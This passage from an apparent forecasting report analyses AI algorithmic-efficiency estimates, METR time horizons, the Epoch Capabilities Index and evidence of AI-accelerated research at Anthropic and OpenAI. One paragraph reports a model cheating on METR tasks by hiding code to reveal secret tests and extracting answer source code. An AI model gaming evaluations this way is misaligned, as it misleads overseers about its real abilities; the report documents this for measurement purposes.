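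Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by pairing seven public training recipes with seven public text collections, all from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Together, the two kinds of improvement saved much less than the product of their separate gains. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44-fold. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the gains are mostly independent. They based that conclusion on test scores at a single compute level, with only one run for each combination.

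It is also unclear how far the result applies to leading models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from strict filtering because bad text uses up their limited capacity, while large models can learn from almost any text. Many improvements to model designs in those years also made larger training runs possible by preventing failures that never occur in small runs. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason to doubt that a measured gain in efficiency mainly reflects new algorithms.

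The main estimates for language models differ so much partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | compute for a given benchmark-based score, leading models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Scher | compute to catch up with an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
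| Gundlach and colleagues | reconstructed gain from known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | public recipes and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

### Why scale-dependence matters for forecasts

Forecasters often project training compute and algorithmic efficiency separately, then multiply them to get effective compute. This is a mistake if the gain in efficiency itself comes from growing compute. Suppose compute has been growing 4× a year and efficiency 3×, and then compute growth slows:

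| Growth of compute | Effective compute if efficiency grows independently | Effective compute if all efficiency gains depend on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12× | 12× |
| 2× | 6× | about 3.5× |
| none | 3× | no growth |

In the last column, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute also halves that of efficiency, from 3× to √3×, or about 1.7×. The two cases are hard to tell apart in past data because compute grew steadily throughout. They give different forecasts only when that growth slows.

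The forecast of time horizons by Whitfill and colleagues also linked algorithmic progress to compute, but through the number of experiments that compute allows. Scale-dependence would slow progress even if researchers kept finding ideas at the same rate as before. It might also make good ideas harder to recognise because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, an innovation with large benefits at scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test.

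Forecasters also risk counting the same gain twice. A series of ever larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, even if nobody improves the design, but shows no growth in efficiency when measured against ordinary transformers. The scaling law for transformers already includes the benefit of their larger exponent, so a forecaster who predicts performance from that law and then adds the historical 3× a year for better algorithms counts some of this benefit again.

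The results also weaken the case for expecting smooth progress. Genewein and colleagues attributed efficiency gains mostly to many small changes, which should arrive fairly regularly. If most of the gain instead came from one new architecture and one correction to how developers used it, the steady trend mainly reflected steady growth in compute. Extrapolating a trend cannot predict when the next such architecture will appear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) is more cautious and calls scale-dependence only weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress.

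There is also some evidence that efficiency can improve without larger training runs. Anson Ho observes that models became more capable during a recent year when training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. However, the benefits of better data might depend on scale too, and no one has tested this with large models. For now, a forecaster should treat the two columns of the table as limits and expect a compute slowdown to reduce efficiency gains without ending them.

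### Post-training

The estimates capture little of the progress in post-training (the work developers do on a model after its initial training, including reinforcement learning) because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Anson Ho's review lists a few rough figures. One study found that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Another put the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, at about tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has informally mentioned 3× a year, without giving its reasoning.

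Efficiency gains from reasoning models are difficult to add to the others. These models need more compute each time they answer, so part of the compute they appear to save in training is instead used at inference.

Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about 10× a year when all kinds of training are included, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, though he says his answer might change from day to day. If compute grew 4× a year and the two rates could be multiplied, effective compute would take 6.6 years to grow a millionfold if efficiency improved 2× a year, and 2.6 years if it improved 50× a year.

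## Long-run series of AI test results

Extrapolating AI capabilities requires test results that span many years, but few tests stay useful that long. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. New, harder benchmarks can't distinguish between older models, which all score about zero. Ho and colleagues, whose index of 38 benchmarks also produced the sixfold estimate of algorithmic efficiency, give examples of both problems. GPT-2 would do no better than its much weaker predecessor on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get almost perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

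To build longer series, researchers can grade tasks by how long people take to do them, since that scale has no maximum, or use a statistical model to combine many short-lived benchmarks into one scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times its testers took when they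 checked the task.

METR then runs each model six times on every task, inside a program that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a fault in the task instead of solving it, and rescore them where necessary. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model takes. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

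The next step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

P is the predicted success rate on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because P is 50% when t equals H. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, H / 4^(1/β).

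METR originally estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These estimates imply a β of about 0.58, which makes the curve quite flat: the model should pass about 71% of one-hour tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, an error of five percentage points in the measured success rate near the middle changes the horizon by about 40%.

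A 50% horizon means something between the model reliably completing half of the tasks of that length and having even odds on each of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, using only models that set a record when they came out.

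### The series so far

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main steps in the series up to Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

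Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, or one doubling about every 141 days.

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the period covered. The original seven-month estimate covered models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but recent progress looked faster. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

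By November 2026, people were citing a doubling time of four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributes it to METR's original plot.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches a 50% success rate at a longer task length, so too strong a penalty would inflate the horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. At a doubling time of 89 days, the difference is less than four weeks of progress.

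### Too few long tasks

A much larger problem is that METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR, 2026). The January expansion raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

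In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR doesn't test every leading model. When it added Mythos Preview, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. An apparent pause or jump in the series can therefore come from METR's choice of models.

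Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. No treatment is obviously right, because counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it avoided, and counting them as failures may hide an ability to do the task honestly.

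Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and introduced a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons. Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks than the original set, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

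Timing humans becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. Three attempts at a one-month task would take three months of skilled work, and some would probably fail. METR will have to rely more on estimated times, so its measurements will be weakest for the long tasks that matter most for forecasts.

### How much the human times matter

The human times are uncertain even for short tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong forum post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much this uncertainty affects the results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although the estimate may be based on only a few attempts and excludes people who failed. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But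 the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more robust because, as with estimates of training compute, an error changes the slope only if it grows with task length, not if it is the same at every length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such a growing error. If it did, an ordinary professional would need longer for the hard tasks than METR assumes, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the published trend.

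METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long for experienced staff, because the people it hires start without knowing the project, like new employees or freelancers. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what someone who knows the job does in a day. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at quite different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded only 46% of the time on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, well below what a horizon of 12 hours or more would suggest.

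Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability, which he considers generative AI's main weakness. This is a good objection to treating the horizon as the length of job one can hand over to an AI. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about seven seconds, although the curve is not trustworthy that far out. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

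The objection is weaker against the trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Marcus is also right that METR can still measure 80% horizons with its tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, well within the range the tasks cover. For models released in 2026, the 80% series is probably the better one to extrapolate.

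### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines each model's benchmark scores into a single number and doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. It uses a method that psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI describes the idea as deliberately circular: a model is capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is difficult if capable models score badly on it. A computer can solve for the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty at the same time.

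Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. A model scores 50% when C equals D.

Suppose that α is 1 for two tests and that one model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the model's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the tests are two units apart. If an old model scored 50% on the easy test and a new model scored 50% on the hard one, the new model must be two units more capable than the old one, even though the two models have no test in common.

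Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Although the formula contains no dates, the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

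The formula also shows why scores on a single benchmark approach the maximum so quickly. Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes an increase in capability of 4.4/α. At 0.55 units a year, that takes about 8/α years, or two years for a benchmark with an α of 4.

According to Epoch AI, the public index now uses 41 benchmarks and a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the change of pace in April 2024 and estimated growth of about 15 points a year afterwards.

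OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 161 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a record 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores rose by an average of a little over 15 points a year from o1-mini to Astra.

OpenAI reports that its internal version of the index has risen somewhat faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is weak evidence of a further acceleration. Epoch AI's scores for GPT-5 and Astra also give about 16 points a year over nearly the same period, so much of the difference may come from the starting date. The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 running from 158 to 169, a width equal to about nine months of progress at 14 points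 a year.

### What a point on the index means

An ECI score has no obvious meaning outside the index. Epoch AI translates scores into the results a model would probably get on each benchmark, but only for benchmarks that already exist. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in familiar steps, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but admit it is hard to picture what a system two such steps ahead of today's could do.

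They also converted capability into METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. Their formula, with H in minutes, is

H = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The conversion from capability to horizon works within the range of the data but is less reliable outside it. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4, which Ho and colleagues translate into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula, however, gives about 1,900 hours for that capability, or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Because the horizon depends exponentially on capability, an error of 0.2 in capability roughly doubles or halves the horizon.

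Naam uses a simpler rule, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, which is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The agreement is only partly independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

Naam also describes ECI as designed to reflect exponential growth, but the steady rise is a result and not an assumption, because the model would fit equally well if capability had levelled off. *General capability*, an essay that compares ECI to IQ, makes a better criticism. The modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, so going from 150 to 160 may not be as large an improvement as going from 130 to 140. A forecaster can still use the straight line to predict future ECI scores, but not their effects on the economy.

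A single score also doesn't show how models differ in particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google DeepMind's models showed the opposite pattern. If developers concentrate on the skills that popular benchmarks test, ECI will rise faster than general ability. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them.

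### Testing for acceleration

An extrapolation depends heavily on whether progress has sped up, and a chart alone isn't enough to tell, because almost any noisy series seems to curve upwards somewhere. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the question again with many more reasoning models.

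Epoch AI used four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is time:

| Curve | Form | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | one constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a line for reasoning models and another for the rest | a jump and a new constant rate |
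| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a break between them | at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | a rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite capability at time t₀ |

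A curve with more parameters will usually fit past data better, even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the following six months. Then it added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. The best curve for each series was the one with the smallest average error.

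Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, for example, and another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To check whether a ranking depended on one lucky prediction, Epoch AI removed single observations or short stretches of data and looked at whether a different curve ranked first.

From 2023 onwards, ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line described it best.

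WeirdML may differ because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, the fields that suit reinforcement learning best. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much, which would be consistent with METR's November results on judgement tasks.

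The test gives good reason to reject a single straight line through everything since 2023. It is much less useful for choosing among the alternatives, because several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, and six-month predictions are too short to separate them. Their long-term forecasts differ greatly. With the reasoning split, progress continues at its new rate until something changes. With an exponential curve fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and with a hyperbolic one, the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date.

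Separating reasoning models from other models also depends on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a trend to reasoning models in June 2024, because OpenAI released the first of them that September. A forecaster using this method would therefore have missed the acceleration, and could miss the next one for the same reason.

The timing also doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a 90% acceleration in ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024. With so few record-setting models, a break date could easily be wrong by several months. But other changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used when models answer. Epoch AI does not claim to have separated their effects.

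### How long until a one-month horizon?

A simple extrapolation shows how much the choice of data matters. Take the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as the starting point, and a working month of 167 hours as the target. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/12, or 13.9, which is log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8 doublings. Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time gives the wait:

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
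|---|---|---|---|
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | January 2027 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 7× | June 2027 |
| since 2019, new tasks | 196 days | 3.6× | February 2028 |
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3× | April 2028 |

All four rates come from METR's measurements, but the earliest and latest dates they give are 15 months apart. The gap widens for more distant targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, which would be reached in late November 2027 at the fastest rate and in mid-2030 at the slowest.

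A forecaster who believes progress changed pace in 2024 has a good reason to leave out older models. But a one-off jump biases a trend fitted to a short window. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months, but halfway through a two-year window a new technique suddenly quadruples it. A straight line fitted to the whole window would have a doubling time of about 3.4 months, although the horizon grew at the six-month rate both before and after the jump. METR's window since 2024 contains such a jump if Epoch AI is right that reasoning models brought one as well as a faster trend, so the 89-day figure probably overstates the lasting rate.

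The faster rate might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January update, interprets the recent data as showing growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of computing budgets. Developers could multiply spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was small without raising their total spending much, but once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

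The starting point matters about as much as the rate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, nearly as many as remain before the one-month target. At 131 days per doubling, starting from one end of the interval instead of the other moves the date by 16 months. Starting from the latest record also tends to give dates that are too early, because a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement is too high. Claude Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line. Starting from the fitted line's value in February 2026 would be safer, because the line draws on all the models.

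By 20 November 2026, the rates in the table implied horizons of about 113 hours at 89 days per doubling, 55 hours at 131 days, and 31–33 hours at the two slower rates. METR's older tasks can't distinguish between these horizons, because all are far above 16 hours. Naam reports an indirect estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to put the best available models at 30–40 hours. That is closest to the slower rates, but nobody has checked the conversion from index scores to hours in that range. Until METR can reliably measure horizons this long, mid-2027 is a reasonable central date for a one-month horizon on tasks like METR's, with early 2027 and spring 2028 both plausible.

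## Data from inside AI companies

A forecast based on published tests can be wrong in two ways that only company data can reveal. Models might do well on long test tasks but fail at similar work in a real project, which would make the forecast dates too early. AI systems might also already be speeding up the research that produces their successors, which would make dates based on past growth too late. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released or shared data relevant to these possibilities.

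### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a speed-up is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for data analysis. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data.

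METR relied heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

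Much of the case for a lasting change depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the company had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, published in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by growth at the old rate. The internal models make that less plausible. But dprkay finds that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the chart well, so some of the 1.9-fold acceleration may come from a one-off gain.

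*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Such an index estimates the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so adding models can change the whole scale. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

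METR lists several other reasons it might be wrong. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently increased further, and AECI has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

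The August risk report shows how much such editing can matter. In the published version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. According to Brinsa, the confidential version gave a central estimate just under 2x and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

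### How METR arrived at 80%

METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a figure based on subjective judgement rather than a statistical model. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause because it was confident that this growth had not sped up. It then weighed the remaining explanations using interviews, surveys and internal data. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

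The 80% is a share of the acceleration, which is smaller than Anthropic's total progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On this reading, AI would account for 0.72/1.9, or about 38%, of current progress. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Interviewees gave different explanations for the faster improvement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed, and METR believed that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by helping human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself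 to the most important stages of training, as CNA reports in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong author comments on METR's report and attributes most of the public ECI's acceleration in 2024 to OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

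If AI assistance were the main cause, other leading developers should have sped up at about the same time, since they also use AI heavily in their research. There is little public evidence that they did. The top ECI score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its rate since 2024. METR's judgement deserves to be taken seriously because it saw internal data on reinforcement learning that outsiders have not seen. But with little sign of a second acceleration across the industry, the possibility that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals is hard to dismiss, and it is too early to apply Anthropic's figure of 1.9 to the whole frontier.

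### More spending on research

Researchers who work faster can also make use of more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% leaves this out. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is the compute available for research and development. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times, as much labour. Doubling both labour and compute would also double progress.

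Labour would then account for 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. If this joint increase explained 80% of the total acceleration, AI labour alone would explain 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half once the growth in research compute is included.

This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because research compute also includes the many experiments that never become a finished model. If Anthropic bought the additional compute because AI had made its researchers able to use it, AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from compute. But a company can keep increasing compute only while it can afford and obtain the chips, so the more the acceleration depends on compute, the more a shortage would slow it.

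According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Anthropic's accounts offer only weak support for this explanation. The almost fivefold annual growth in its spending on compute for research and internal use would explain an acceleration only if this spending had grown more slowly in earlier years.

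### Self-reports and controlled trials

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR found. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers.

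Even accurate answers would not imply that the company was developing better models 12 times as fast. Suppose that programming takes up 40% of research time and that AI makes it 12 times faster but speeds up nothing else. Research then takes 0.6 + 0.4/12, or 63%, of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Researchers may spend much of the remaining time waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

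People also take on different work when AI makes it easier. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that measures of how much faster people do their current work miss this change. If a researcher uses AI to produce a dozen charts where one would have been enough, AI may have saved a lot of time per chart without advancing the research much.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

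METR's controlled trials show why self-reports need checking. In the first, published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current models. METR began a larger trial later that year. In the raw results, AI reduced completion time by about 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. In February 2026, METR announced that it would redesign the trial because the estimates were no longer reliable.

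The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case they had to be done without it. Such choices remove the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that working habits have also changed, which makes simple measurements of time on a task less meaningful. He adds that a trial of individual open-source developers is a narrow test of how software teams work.

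The revised results concern older models and a different kind of work, so they do not contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. The first trial's most lasting result is probably the gap between how much time people thought they had saved and how much they had actually saved.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has published the best data on whether test results carry over to research. In September 2026, it reported its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on internal tasks of different lengths. It extended the series in November with more detail and a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period.

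The technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also converts each company's ECI score to a horizon on METR's tasks, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the horizons observed on real tasks.

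METR has not measured these nine- and six-hour horizons. The highest 80% horizon it has published is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam's rule extends the relation to newer models from different companies. An error in that extension would change the size of the gap, but even four hours is 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

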